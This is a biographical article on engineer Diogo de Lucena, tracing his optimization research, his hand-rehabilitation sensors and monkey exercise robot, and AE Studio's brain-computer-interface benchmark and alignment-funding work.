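# Diogo de Lucena: from rehabilitation engineering to chief scientist at AE Studio

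## Education and first engineering jobs in Brazil

Diogo Schwerz de Lucena, who also publishes as Diogo de Lucena, is a Brazilian-trained engineer and the chief scientist of AE Studio, a software and data-science consultancy that also funds research. Lucena worked first on car engines and truck software, then on sensors and robots for people with paralysed hands, and more recently on the safety of AI systems. The main dates are these:

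- **2007–2012:** bachelor's degree in mechatronics in Curitiba, with an exchange year in Prague
- **2011–2012:** engine-control software at Renault
- **2012–2014:** test automation at Volvo Trucks, and a master's degree in electrical engineering (2014)
- **2014–2019:** doctoral research at the University of California, Irvine
- **2019 onward:** a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard, and posts at AE Studio up to chief scientist
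- **2024–2025:** co-authored papers on AI alignment and the inner workings of language models

The main source for the years before 2019 is the curriculum vitae in de Lucena's doctoral dissertation, *New Technologies for On-Demand Hand Rehabilitation in the Living Environment* (Schwerz de Lucena, 2019). AE Studio's undated staff page, *Our team*, lists the Harvard fellowship and the present post. The dates of the recent papers come from an automated bibliography, *Diogo S. de Lucena*.

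AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend and behave honestly and safely. A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into information or commands for a machine. AE Studio, led by Judd Rosenblatt, works on both. Its staff includes alignment researchers as well as the engineers, designers and product managers typical of a consultancy.

### Degrees and scholarships

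Lucena studied control and automation engineering, which deals with machines that measure and correct their own behaviour, at the Pontifícia Universidade Católica do Paraná, a private university in Curitiba. ProUni, a federal programme that funds places at private universities, paid for the whole bachelor's degree. Lucena graduated in 2012 and received the university's best-student award that year. Lucena also reached the final of a 2012 contest in Paris for new ideas in energy management, run by the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric.

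Lucena began doing research well before graduating, through two student projects sponsored by CNPq, Brazil's national research council. The first (2008–2009) involved an operator's interface for calculating performance indicators in industrial systems. The second (2009–2010) dealt with scheduling power stations and led to a conference paper. In 2010, Lucena received an Erasmus Mundus scholarship from the European Union, which paid for a year of electrical engineering at the Czech Technical University in Prague. Lucena completed a master's degree in 2014 at the Universidade Federal do Paraná, a public university in Curitiba.

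### Renault and Volvo

Lucena began at Renault in 2011 as an intern in calibration and software development for flex-fuel engines, which are common in Brazil and burn petrol, ethanol or any mixture of the two. A kilogram of petrol needs about 14.7 kilograms of air to burn completely, while a kilogram of ethanol needs about nine. For the same intake of air, the engine's control unit must therefore inject roughly 60% more fuel by mass for pure ethanol than for pure petrol, and it must estimate the mixture while the engine runs. Calibration means choosing the numbers in the control unit's tables, such as how long an injector stays open at a given speed and load. Lucena tested new calibrations in vehicles and also tested the equipment engineers used for calibration.

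In 2012 Lucena became a product engineering analyst at the same company. The work moved from adjusting the numbers to designing the control logic in the simulation program Simulink. Lucena also simulated the logic, wrote test cases, tracked defects and supported the team that validated the finished software. The vita lists "module in loop" tests, presumably the usual procedure of running control logic against a simulated engine before putting it into a real one.

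Lucena then worked at Volvo Trucks from 2012 to 2014 as a programmer and leader of the test automation team. He defined the architecture for automated testing, designed the test cases and wrote the scripts that ran them. The vita does not specify which software the team tested, or where. Both manufacturers have plants in the Curitiba area, and the Volvo job overlapped with his master's degree.

All of this work was industrial control and software testing. The vita, which runs to 2019, lists no AI safety work. Checking truck software and alignment both involve finding out whether a system does what its designers intended, but the truck job doesn't show that he was interested in alignment early on.

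### Heuristic optimization

Nearly all of his research in these years used heuristic optimization, a family of methods that search for a good solution by trial and selection, without a guarantee of finding the best one. Engineers use them when calculus is of little help, either because the quantity they want to minimize changes abruptly as the design changes, or because it has many separate low points and a downhill search would get stuck in the first one it reached.

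Lucena's undergraduate thesis used differential evolution, a method introduced by Storn and Price. According to *A New Multi-Objective Optimization Algorithm*, they credited it with a simple structure, ease of use, speed and robustness. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and uses the differences between them to create new candidates. The user sets the population size N, a weight F and a crossover constant CR.

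A small example shows one step. Suppose the task is to minimise f(x, y) = x² + y², whose lowest point is obviously (0, 0), with a population of four:

| Candidate | Position | Value of f |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | 20 |
| B | (2, 1) | 5 |
| C | (1, 3) | 10 |
| D | (3, 2) | 13 |

To challenge A, the algorithm draws the other three in random order, say B, C, D. It subtracts D from C, multiplies the difference by F and adds the result to B. With F = 0.5:

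B + 0.5 × (C − D) = (2, 1) + 0.5 × (−2, 1) = (1, 1.5)

Crossover then mixes this new point with A. If CR is 0.9, each coordinate comes from the new point with probability 0.9 and from A otherwise, but at least one must come from the new point. If the first coordinate comes from the new point and the second from A, the trial candidate is (1, 2), with a value of 5. This is lower than A's 20, so the trial replaces A, and the population's average value falls from 12 to 8.25. If the trial had been worse, A would have stayed. The algorithm does the same for B, C and D to complete one generation, then starts the next.

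The differences between candidates also set the size of the steps. When the candidates are far apart, the steps are large and the search covers a wide area. As the candidates converge on a low point, the steps shrink automatically. This can also make the method fail, because if the whole population converges on a poor solution, the differences nearly disappear and the search stalls there.

The thesis was titled *Multiobjective Differential Evolution applied to Filter Optimization*. A filter lets some frequencies through and blocks others, and multiobjective optimization judges each design on more than one measure. For example, three designs might be scored on how much they distort the wanted frequencies and how much they leak the unwanted ones, with lower scores being better. If design P scores (2, 5), design Q scores (3, 3) and design R scores (4, 4), there is no reason to build R, because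 Q beats it on both measures. Neither P nor Q beats the other on both, because P distorts less but Q leaks less.

The engineer could add the two scores. With equal weights, Q wins by 6 to 7. If distortion counts three times as much as leakage, P wins by 11 to 12. The result depends on the weights, which the engineer has to choose before seeing the available designs. A multiobjective method avoids this by returning every design that no other design beats on all counts, a set known as the Pareto front. Here it would return P and Q and leave the choice to a person. Differential evolution can be adapted to do this by changing how it compares a trial design with the candidate it might replace. In one common version, if neither beats the other on all counts, both stay in the population temporarily. At the end of the generation, the algorithm cuts the population back to size, favouring designs on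 the front and designs that differ from their neighbours.

Goudos and Sahalos used a method of this type to design filters for wireless communications in *Pareto Optimal Microwave Filter Design Using Multiobjective Differential Evolution* (2010), so Lucena had picked a current technique and a recognised application. In 2013 Lucena presented a paper with the same title as the thesis, co-authored with Sebastiani and Coelho, at a Brazilian conference on intelligent automation.

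### The early papers

Leandro dos Santos Coelho, who would supervise Lucena's master's thesis, co-wrote all four of the optimization papers that Lucena published between 2010 and 2013. Two of these dealt with economic dispatch, the problem of dividing electricity demand among power stations at the lowest cost. If each station's cost curve is smooth and bends upward, calculus shows that one more megawatt should cost the same at every station that isn't already at its limit. Heuristic methods are useful when the cost curves have ripples, as those of real steam turbines do, or when an operator wants low emissions as well as low cost.

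In their 2010 paper from the second CNPq project, Lucena, Cocco and Coelho used a quantum evolutionary algorithm with several objectives. Such algorithms run on ordinary computers and use only some notation from quantum mechanics. They usually represent a candidate solution as a row of probabilities instead of fixed zeros and ones. Each bit has an angle, and the chance of drawing a 1 is the square of the angle's sine. At 45 degrees, the chance is one half. If the best solution so far has a 1 in that place, the algorithm turns the angle slightly to make a 1 more likely. At 55 degrees, the chance is about 67%. The population can produce almost any solution early on, but the range narrows later.

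In the other dispatch paper, Maidl, Lucena and Coelho (2013) applied a modified firefly algorithm to thermal power stations. In Xin-She Yang's original algorithm, better candidate solutions are brighter, and dimmer candidates move towards brighter ones, more strongly when they are close. Also in 2013, Sebastiani, Lucena and Coelho used a multiobjective genetic algorithm to balance distance against security in transport routes.

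In a 2015 paper with Finotto, da Silva and Valášek, de Lucena applied the quantum-inspired approach to a problem in structural engineering, the design of cabled trusses, which are rigid frameworks of hinged bars and cables. In *Single-Objective Sizing and Topology Optimization of Cabled-Trusses Using Genetic Algorithms*, Finotto and Valášek had looked for the lightest such structures. Their method chose which members to include and how thick to make them, and used a nonlinear, step-by-step calculation to find how each design behaved under load. A cable can pull but not push, so the path of the forces depends on which cables are tight, which in turn depends on the forces. The problem involves many yes-or-no choices, so it suits a method that works on strings of bits.

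Lucena was the first author of the 2010 dispatch paper and the filter paper, and the second author of the others. The vita lists titles but not results, so it is good evidence of the range of his work but not of how well the methods performed. Two papers with W. R. da Silva are separate from this line of work. One, from 2011, was about the surface appearance of precast concrete. The other, from 2018, when Lucena was already at Irvine, was about detecting cracks in concrete from images, and is the only publication in the vita with deep learning in its title.

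### The master's thesis

For the master's degree Lucena compared heuristic methods on a problem in machine learning: how to tune support vector machines that identify motor activities. A support vector machine is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into two classes. It draws a boundary between the classes and makes the empty margin on either side as wide as it can. Real examples overlap, so it has to tolerate some mistakes, and it minimises

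½‖w‖² + C × (sum of margin violations)

where a smaller ‖w‖ means a wider margin. The user chooses C. A large C punishes every violation and produces a boundary that bends to fit the training examples; a small C accepts more violations for the sake of a wider margin.

Most users also choose a second number, γ. To draw curved boundaries, the machine compares examples through a similarity function, often exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between two examples. At a distance of 2, a γ of 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.67, while a γ of 2 gives 0.0003. With the larger γ, each training example affects only its immediate surroundings, and the machine tends to memorise the examples instead of learning a general rule.

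There is no formula for the best C and γ, so one has to pick a pair, train the machine and count its errors on examples it has not seen. With 200 such examples, the error rate can change only in steps of half a percentage point, so it has flat stretches and sudden jumps, with no slope to follow. This makes the problem well suited to differential evolution and related methods. Each candidate is a pair (C, γ), and the error rate replaces f in the example above.

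Multiclass classification makes the search larger. A support vector machine separates two classes, so a common way to handle four is to train one machine for each pair, six in all, and choose the class with the most votes. If each machine has its own C and γ, there are twelve numbers to set. Trying every combination of 20 values for each number would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ trials, while tuning the machines one at a time would take only 2,400. The case for a heuristic search is therefore much stronger if the machines are tuned jointly.

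The problem can also have several objectives. Santos (2019) treated the tuning of support vector machines this way in *Seleção de Parâmetros de Máquinas de Vetores de Suporte Usando Otimização Multiobjetivo*, a doctoral thesis at Brasília that Coelho co-supervised. Reducing errors on the training examples often requires a more complicated boundary, which takes longer to evaluate and may do worse on new data.

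Lucena's support vector machines probably worked on brain recordings, but this is not certain. The Brazilian catalogue record for *Comparação de Meta-Heirísticas na Otimização de SVM-Multiclasses* (2014) names Coelho as supervisor and omits the student, but the title, university and year match the thesis in Lucena's vita. The record's subject terms include "Brain-computer interface". In a typical experiment of that type, people imagine moving a hand or a foot while electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity, and a classifier identifies the imagined movement. But a program can also identify motor activities from muscle signals or motion sensors, and a subject term is weak evidence of what a thesis measured. The record has no abstract and doesn't give the data set, number of participants, accuracy or best-performing heuristic.

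In 2013 the Brazilian government awarded Lucena a four-year doctoral fellowship from its Science without Borders programme, which Lucena used to study at Irvine.

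## Sensors and robots for hand rehabilitation at Irvine and Harvard

At Irvine, Lucena joined the Biorobotics Laboratory of David Reinkensmeyer, an engineer who builds machines for retraining movement after a stroke or spinal cord injury. Lucena taught in a mechanical systems course there. Lucena became managing editor of the *Journal of NeuroEngineering and Rehabilitation* in 2015 and finished the doctorate in 2019. In the dissertation, Lucena thanks several colleagues, including Sumner Norman, for their knowledge and friendship.

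### Too little practice

A stroke often weakens one hand more than the other. People can do most everyday tasks with one hand, so they come to rely on the stronger one. The weaker hand then gets less practice and loses more of its ability, which gives them even less reason to use it. Rehabilitation researchers call this learned non-use.

Therapy does little to make up for the lost practice. Schwerz de Lucena cites observational studies of hundreds of therapy sessions, in which patients averaged about 40 arm and hand repetitions per session. Estimates from animal experiments put the useful number at hundreds to thousands a day. Longer sessions cost too much, and few patients keep up with the printed home exercises that therapists usually give them. Constraint-induced movement therapy is well supported by evidence, but patients must wear a mitten on the good hand for 90% of their waking hours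 and train the weak one for at least six hours a day.

Lucena worked on two ways to get more practice outside the clinic. One was a wristband that counts hand movements the way a pedometer counts steps. The other was a robot that hangs on a monkey's cage and gives the animal treats for exercising.

### Counting hand movements

Justin Rowe, Reinkensmeyer and two colleagues described the wristband, called the Manumeter, in 2013, before Lucena worked on it. The wearer has a small magnet in a ring on the index finger, and four magnetometers in the band sense how the magnetic field changes as the fingers and wrist move. The original software used a neural network to estimate joint angles. Researchers had to calibrate it for each person, and early users couldn't relate to its output, the total angle their joints had travelled.

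In *Magnetically Counting Hand Movements* (2021), Schwerz de Lucena, Rowe and colleagues described HAND (Hand Activity estimated by Nonlinear Detection), a simpler algorithm that counts separate movements and needs no calibration.

The algorithm first removes Earth's magnetic field from the readings. Turning the arm changes the sensors' angle to Earth's field, so the readings change even if the hand is still. However, Earth's field is practically the same at every sensor in the band, while the ring's field is stronger at the two sensors nearer the hand. Suppose that, along one axis, Earth contributes 500 units and the ring contributes 30 at a near sensor and 20 at a far one. The readings are 530 and 520, and the difference is 10. If the arm turns and Earth's contribution drops to 300, the readings become 330 and 320, but the difference is still 10. The algorithm calculates this difference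 on the left and right sides of the band and averages the two, so the band works on either wrist.

A filter then smooths out fluctuations faster than about eight per second. The band takes 52.6 readings a second, so a typical hand movement, which lasts 200 to 700 milliseconds, spans roughly 10 to 37 readings. During a movement the signal rises or falls for many readings in a row, while noise soon changes direction. The algorithm therefore ignores very small changes and counts how many successive changes go in the same direction on each of three axes.

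To decide how long a run has to be, the team recorded data with no hand movement, measured the standard deviation of the run lengths and multiplied it by a scale factor. In the paper's example, the standard deviation is 1.5 and the factor is 4:

1.5 × 4 = 6 samples

The algorithm then registers a count if at least two axes show six or more successive changes in one direction, which takes about a ninth of a second. A single axis can also trigger a count, but only with a longer run. After each count, the algorithm resets when the signal reverses or after two seconds.

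Requiring a run lets the algorithm use a threshold close to the noise level, so it can detect gentle movements without counting every random fluctuation. If noise behaved like coin tosses, six changes in the same direction would occur once in 32 tries on one axis, and about once in a thousand on two given axes at once. Filtered noise has longer runs because neighbouring readings are similar, which is a good reason to measure run lengths instead of assuming them.

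To choose the algorithm's settings, the team had eight healthy volunteers copy 50 hand postures with their arms at rest, then make 200 arm movements with the hand in a splint. The settings had to keep the algorithm from counting movements of the splinted hand without making it miss real ones. The final settings, with a scale factor of 5, gave errors of about 4% on the arm exercise and 10% on the hand exercise.

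### How accurate the counts were

The headline accuracy of about 85% comes from tests in which a motor swung the ring through 986 wrist movements and 986 finger movements for each of three simulated hand sizes. Accuracy ranged from 94% for finger movements of a small hand to 70% for finger movements of a large one. Most of the missed movements were slow or small, and in the worst case the algorithm detected fewer than one in five.

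With people, the band overcounted instead. When Schwerz de Lucena and colleagues asked for 50 movements, it counted about 4% too many for healthy volunteers and about 20% too many for stroke survivors. Some stroke survivors probably reached a posture in two or three movements, each of which counted. Phones and metal objects also added false counts. One participant lost the ring and wore the band without it for six days, and the band still registered about 200 counts an hour. Walking produced false counts too, but fewer than half as many per step as with a wrist accelerometer.

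The team then used the band to test an idea about learned non-use, that people hardly use a weak hand at home until its ability passes a threshold. Nicolas Schweighofer and colleagues had based this idea on patients' own reports. Lucena's team sent 29 stroke survivors home with the Manumeter and compared their hourly counts with their scores on the Box and Blocks Test, which measures how many small blocks a person can move over a partition in one minute. Most people who scored below 30, about half the normal score, registered around 200 counts an hour whatever their score. Above 30, the counts rose steadily with the score. Two people with low scores had relatively high counts, and both were college students much younger than the rest.

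This is consistent with a threshold, but the device may exaggerate it. The flat part of the curve is at the same level as the false counts the band records without the ring, so small amounts of real use could be hard to detect. People with weaker hands also tend to move them slowly, and the algorithm misses slow movements. The paper cites an accelerometer study of 76 patients that found a similar pattern with a less distinct threshold.

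### The feedback trial

In *Providing Real-Time Wearable Feedback to Increase Hand Use after Stroke*, Schwerz de Lucena, Rowe and colleagues (2022) tested whether a count of hand movements could get people to use a weak hand more, as pedometers get healthy people to walk more. They recruited 22 people at least six months after a stroke and split them at random into two groups of 11. Two people dropped out. Everyone wore the Manumeter for three weeks and received a booklet of exercises to do for three hours a week. The control group's screen showed only the time. The feedback group also saw their hand count, a daily goal and an emoji that smiled or frowned. A therapist who didn't know which group each person was in tested their hands before the three weeks, just afterwards and three months later.

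The goal depended on r, the Box and Blocks score of the weak hand divided by that of the other hand:

- if r is below 0.5, the goal is 1320 × r + 540 counts an hour
- if r is 0.5 or more, the goal is 1200 counts an hour

Someone who moves 15 blocks with the weak hand and 60 with the other has a ratio of 0.25. The goal is 1320 × 0.25 + 540 = 870 counts an hour, or 8,700 over the ten hours the team expected people to wear the band each day. In the earlier home study, most people with a score of about 15 registered only about 200 an hour. The team deliberately set hard targets for people who had some ability but weren't using it. Participants met their goals on about 35% of days.

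The feedback changed during the trial. The first three people in the feedback group had an emoji that tracked the previous ten minutes and a light that blinked when they fell behind. They disliked the light around other people and couldn't see how their movements affected the emoji. The team replaced both with a game in which the wearer tried to make 30 movements in 30 seconds, 20 times a day.

The main results were:

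| | Feedback group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worn per day | 11.2 | 10.1 |
| Daily increase in counts per hour | 9.0 (p = 0.012) | 4.87 (p = 0.059) |
| Change in blocks moved after three weeks | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| Change in blocks moved three months later | +3.2 | +0.44 |

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By the end, hand use had risen significantly in the feedback group, by about 2,000 counts a day. It also rose in the control group, by about 1,000 counts a day calculated the same way, but that rise was not significant because its p-value was just above 0.05.

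Schwerz de Lucena and colleagues tested whether feedback made a difference by comparing the two slopes directly, and found no significant difference (p = 0.31). The published p-values imply standard errors of roughly 3.2 and 2.4 for the slopes. The slopes differ by 4.1, with a standard error of about 4, so the gap could easily be chance. The paper's abstract gives the result for each group but not the direct comparison, and its conclusion that feedback can temporarily change hand disuse is stronger than the trial supports. Both groups received the exercise booklet, which could explain at least part of the rise.

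The groups did not differ significantly on any clinical test, including the main one, the Box and Blocks score at three months. Both groups improved on tests of arm and hand movement and in their own ratings of how well they used the hand. Hand use was also similar in the two groups on the follow-up day, when nobody received feedback. The team had planned the trial to detect a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate one.

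### Why the dissertation and the paper differ

In the dissertation, Schwerz de Lucena called the same feedback "ineffective" at increasing hand use. The dissertation and the 2022 paper analyzed data from the same trial differently. The dissertation compared each person's hand use, minute by minute, with a baseline recorded on the day of the first laboratory visit, using only the times of day that the baseline covered. It found no significant difference between groups and no significant change over time. The 2022 paper left the baseline out of its main analysis and measured the trend across the three weeks.

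This made sense because hand use varies a lot from day to day and the baseline covered only part of one day. Three people had baselines far above their usual range, perhaps because the visit had motivated them or disrupted their routine. In the paper's test, the baselines of 6 out of 17 people also differed significantly from their later averages, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the test treats the baseline as an exact figure. If days vary independently, an ordinary day would differ significantly from the average more than half the time.

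The trend is probably the better measure of change during the three weeks, but the team reported it after an earlier analysis had found nothing, so the p-value of 0.012 calls for some caution. The trial was meant to test whether people with feedback increased their hand use more than people without it, and neither analysis found that they did.

The paper suggests that fatigue is one reason. A person who averages 400 counts an hour would need about 120 more for the increase to stand out from normal variation. Walking 120 steps takes a minute or two, but opening and closing the hand 120 times is tiring even for a healthy person. In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, Reinkensmeyer (2026) looks back on 35 years in the field and concludes that current care makes it nearly impossible for patients to practice enough for more than a modest recovery.

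### Measuring the quality of movement

Lucena also looked for something other than quantity to measure. For a study first published in 2017, nine men who had had strokes wore accelerometers on both wrists for about nine hours. The team calculated jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is higher when movement is less smooth. It then compared the two arms during one-handed movements:

jerk asymmetry = (weak arm − other arm) ÷ (weak arm + other arm)

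The average jerk was 3.56 g per second for the weak arm and 1.56 for the other, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Putting these averages into the formula gives 2.00 ÷ 5.12, or about 0.39, where 0 would mean that both arms had equal average jerk.

The team combined this measure with a similar one for acceleration, a measure of how much people used each arm, and four clinical scores. Using principal component analysis, which groups measures that vary together, they found two main patterns. The first accounted for 55% of the variation and linked the clinical scores to the amount of arm use. The second accounted for 31% and consisted of the two new measures. Schwerz de Lucena interpreted the second pattern as information about the quality of movement that standard tests miss.

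That may be right, but the 31% is weak support for it. Jerk is calculated from acceleration, so the two new measures are likely to rise and fall together. If all seven measures carry equal weight, any two that rise and fall together account for about 29% of the variation, whether or not they are related to recovery. The study would need to show that jerk asymmetry predicts something patients or therapists care about, and nine people are too few to show that.

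### A robot for monkeys with spinal injuries

The animal project began in 2014, in collaboration with a spinal cord injury consortium of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Researchers there were testing stem-cell treatments in rhesus monkeys before moving to human patients. Patients in such a trial would also receive intensive rehabilitation, because practice influences which connections new nerve cells make. The monkeys needed similar training, but they couldn't be instructed to exercise.

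The team built the Bimanual Vending Machine to address this. The monkey used its right hand, which the injury had weakened, to grip, push, pull or turn a handle. Each movement brought a cart of yogurt-covered raisins or almonds closer through a clear tunnel, and the monkey took the treat with its left hand. If the monkey let go of the handle, the cart slid back. This stopped most animals from doing the whole task with the good hand, although two found a partial way around it.

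Trainers started each monkey on a mode that rewarded any touch and gradually moved it to one that required real effort. Of the 37 monkeys that trained before injury, 27 reached the hardest mode. The main analysis covered the 13 that used that mode both before and after injury without cheating. They touched the handle in 92% of 30-second periods before the injury and 88% afterwards, which was not a significant difference. But these were the animals that had done best with the machine, and the trainers made the task easier after the injury. The monkeys' exercise rate fell from 57 repetitions a minute to 30.

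The team also wanted more exercise per treat, since the animals could eat only a limited number. One method was to make rewards rarer. When the cart reached the end of the tunnel, the computer randomly chose whether to release it or send it back to the start. With a 3% chance of release, eight monkeys averaged 65 repetitions per reward. The other method was to release the treat every time but require more work. At the highest setting, grips had to add up to 200 newtons, for example four grips of 50 newtons or ten of 20. Five monkeys averaged 35 repetitions per reward with this method.

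Three monkeys steadily lost interest during hour-long sessions with a low chance of reward. Over 80 weeks, the average engagement of the 13 animals fell to about 50% as trainers lengthened sessions and lowered the chance of a reward. The team aimed for 4,500 repetitions in three weeks, a figure based on experiments with rats. Two monkeys reached it, one with each method.

The dissertation describes the robot as based on "reinforcement learning", which here means that the monkeys learned from rewards. The position of the cart showed them whether a movement was working. In one experiment with four uninjured monkeys, the team stopped rewarding grips, and the animals pushed, pulled and turned the handle more. They still gripped it, perhaps because a handle is hard to pull without squeezing. Then a pulley began to slip, so pushing and pulling barely moved the cart, and the monkeys turned the handle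 more. The team treated the fault as another stage of the experiment.

These results show that injured monkeys will exercise a weak hand for treats, but not that the exercise helped them recover. According to the dissertation, one animal's grip grew stronger after a stem-cell graft, but there was no comparison that could separate the effects of the graft, the training and natural healing. Lucena presented the lab's work on this subject in a keynote at the seventh International Symposium on Regenerative Rehabilitation in Seattle. The research and training network AR3T lists the lecture as given on Reinkensmeyer's behalf.

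### The Harvard fellowship

After the doctorate, Lucena became a postdoctoral fellow in Harvard's Biodesign Lab, where doctoral students have worked on soft exosuits for walking and fabric robots for arm rehabilitation. This research is similar to Lucena's work at Irvine, but the lab's *Lab Alumni* page lists only Lucena's role and next job, not the fellowship's dates or project.

Lucena's address is Harvard's engineering school on the February 2021 paper and AE Studio on the September 2022 paper, which narrows down the dates of the move. Both papers report research done at Irvine, so they aren't evidence of what Lucena worked on at Harvard. The alumni page lists Lucena's next job as data scientist at AE Studio, in Brazil.

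## From data scientist to chief scientist at AE Studio

The addresses on Lucena's papers suggest a move to AE Studio between early 2021 and late 2022, but this range is rough because journals take months to publish a paper and the printed address can be out of date. The data scientist title on the Harvard Biodesign Lab's alumni list could also be years old, since the list still describes a former student as "starting in 2017" at MIT.

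The company's biographies of Lucena don't date the promotion to chief scientist. AE Studio used the new title when it announced that Lucena would attend a neurotechnology workshop in San Francisco on 11 October 2025, so the promotion came between early 2021 and that date. It probably came before the very end of that period, because *Unlocking the Mind*, an undated AE Studio page about BCIs, lists Lucena as chief scientist and Mike Vaiana as a senior data scientist. Vaiana was research director by the time of the workshop announcement. But the company may have written the two biographies on the page at different times.

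According to the biography there, Lucena led teams of engineers, designers and clinicians at Irvine and during the Harvard fellowship to build rehabilitation systems that patients could use on demand.

### How client work pays for research

AE Studio was founded in 2016 and has grown to more than 100 people. Most of them build software and data systems for clients, such as the Brazilian airline Azul. The company originally planned to invest its consulting profits in startups and use the returns to speed up BCI research. It hoped BCIs would help people solve alignment by increasing human abilities.

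The company says it avoids venture capital and private equity because investors push for short-term profit. It fears that in BCI, this could lead to products that sell people's neural data to advertisers without consent. Paying for research out of consulting income avoids that pressure, but a bad year for the consultancy could shrink the research budget.

The funding has since changed, at least in part. According to the company's timeline, consulting profits went into alignment research, and from 2024 some clients, including the interpretability company Goodfire, were also working on alignment. AE Studio's current alignment page, *We do alignment work on neglected approaches*, describes the company's research team as "independent and grant-funded". Neither account gives the amount from each source.

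### The turn to alignment

AE Studio began working on BCIs in 2021, partly because it didn't trust companies such as Meta and Neuralink to control the technology. It says it turned to alignment in 2022 because GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were released so quickly, though the date is approximate, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. If powerful AI was coming sooner than expected, BCIs probably wouldn't make people smarter in time to help with alignment. Few people were working on alignment directly, so the company decided to work on it too.

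In May 2022 Blackrock Neurotech, which makes brain implants, announced that AE Studio would help improve the software for MoveAgain, its BCI system for people with paralysis, according to Auganix's *Blackrock Neurotech partners with AE Studio to advance training and calibration* (2022). The US Food and Drug Administration had given MoveAgain a "breakthrough device" designation, which speeds up review but is not approval for sale.

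AE Studio calls its alignment policy "neglected approaches". It argues that nobody knows which ideas will work and that most of the field's money and talent goes to a few of them, so it makes sense to try many others, even if each is unlikely to succeed. Suppose the company tries 20 ideas, each with an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The main weakness of this argument is that it assumes the ideas succeed or fail independently. If they tend to fail for the same reason, such as working on small models but not on more capable ones, the overall chance of success could be much closer to 2%. Splitting staff and money 20 ways could also reduce each idea's chance, and some popular approaches may be popular because they are better. The company also points to its own survey, in which fewer than one in ten alignment researchers thought current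 methods would solve the problem before AI matches humans across most tasks. That is a reason to look for new ideas, but it doesn't show that the neglected ones are good.

### The Neural Latents Benchmark

The company's best-known result in neurotechnology is winning the first phase of the Neural Latents Benchmark, a competition to model brain activity. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and an implant records these from only about a hundred of the many millions of neurons in the area that controls movement. But the activity of neighbouring neurons tends to vary together, so a good model should be able to estimate the activity of other neurons from the recorded ones.

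To test this, *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (Pei, Ye and colleagues, 2021) used recordings from monkeys and hid the activity of some neurons. In the largest data set, a monkey reached around barriers in a virtual maze while electrodes recorded 182 neurons over 2,869 trials. For the test trials, contestants received spike counts from about three quarters of the neurons, in five-millisecond steps, and had to predict the firing rates of the rest. The organizers kept the real activity of those remaining neurons on a private server. The other main data sets came from a monkey reaching for random targets, a monkey whose arm the equipment sometimes bumped, and a monkey reproducing time intervals.

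The main score is in bits per spike:

(log-likelihood of the model's rates − log-likelihood of a flat rate) ÷ (number of spikes × log 2)

The likelihood is the probability of the real spike counts if the predicted rates were correct. The organizers calculated it with the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events. The flat rate is the neuron's average rate, so a model scores above zero only if it does better than always predicting that average.

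For example, suppose a hidden neuron fires twice in ten time steps, an average of 0.2 spikes per step. A model predicts 0.3 for each of the first five steps and 0.1 for each of the last five. These predictions add up to two spikes, the same as a flat rate of 0.2, so only the predictions at the moments of firing affect the score. If both spikes come in the first half, the score is log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or 0.58. If one comes in each half, the score is the average of log₂(1.5) and log₂(0.5), or −0.21, which means the model did worse than the flat rate.

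AE Studio scored 0.368 on the maze data. For a model that predicts the right total number of spikes, this score means that when a neuron fired, the predicted rate was typically about 29% above that neuron's average. The equivalent figure for the best of the organizers' own models was 26%.

### The winning method

AE Studio started with the Neural Data Transformer, an open-source program by Joel Ye and Chethan Pandarinath, two of the benchmark's organizers. A transformer is the type of neural network used in large language models. This one processes a whole trial at once and learns which moments help predict which others. During training, the program hides randomly chosen spike counts, and the network learns to predict firing rates that make the hidden counts likely.

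Hodgeson explained in *BCI* (2022), on the company's blog, that the company's main contributions were tuning and averaging. Tuning means choosing settings such as the number of layers in the network. In *STNDT* (2022), Le and Shlizerman adopted the company's approach, Bayesian optimization, which trains models with various settings, estimates how the settings affect the score, and uses the estimate to choose what to try next. They then averaged the rates predicted by their best models. With this scoring rule, an average prediction always scores at least as well as the individual predictions do on average, though it can score below the best of them.

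Le and Shlizerman's averaged model beat AE Studio's entry on all four main data sets, as did a single model called TERN from Meghanath, Jimenez and Makin (2023), in *Inferring Population Dynamics in Macaque Cortex*. The scores in bits per spike were:

| Model | Maze | Random targets | Bumped arm | Time intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Neural Data Transformer | 0.323 | 0.175 | 0.262 | 0.172 |
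| AutoLFADS, another organizers' model | 0.336 | 0.187 | 0.257 | 0.183 |
| AE Studio, best single model | 0.360 | 0.193 | 0.280 | 0.173 |
| AE Studio, averaged models | 0.368 | 0.205 | 0.286 | 0.189 |
| STNDT, averaged models | 0.386 | 0.210 | 0.290 | 0.194 |
| TERN, single model | 0.376 | 0.211 | 0.292 | 0.190 |

On the maze data, AE Studio's best single model achieved about four fifths of the company's total improvement over the original transformer. That gain probably came from tuning, although the company also used its own version of the code, which may have included other changes. On the time-interval data, tuning hardly helped, and nearly all the gain came from averaging.

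AE Studio took the lead on 18 November 2021 and won the first phase, which closed on 7 January 2022. It published its code and released 9.2 gigabytes of saved models so the organizers could check the result. It also paid for the second phase, which ended that April, according to the Neural Latents Benchmark's *Challenge Guidelines*. In July 2022, Purdue University announced that Meghanath, Jimenez and Makin had won the competition.

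During the contest, Hodgeson wrote in *Building the best model of brain activity* (2021) that the company's models were "the most adept at recognizing patterns in neural data" of any machine-learning group interested in BCIs. The benchmark doesn't support such a broad claim. Predicting hidden neurons better doesn't always make it easier to work out what an animal is doing, which matters more for a BCI. On the maze data, AE Studio's model explained 91.1% of the variation in hand velocity and AutoLFADS explained 91.0%. The gain was larger on the bumped-arm data, from 84.9% to 90.0%.

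A working BCI must also cope with changes in the brain over time, which the benchmark didn't test. Sumner Norman, then AE Studio's chief neuroscientist, called the need for constant recalibration a major problem in an interview with Freeman, in *Brain–computer interfaces*.

### Credit for the neurotechnology work

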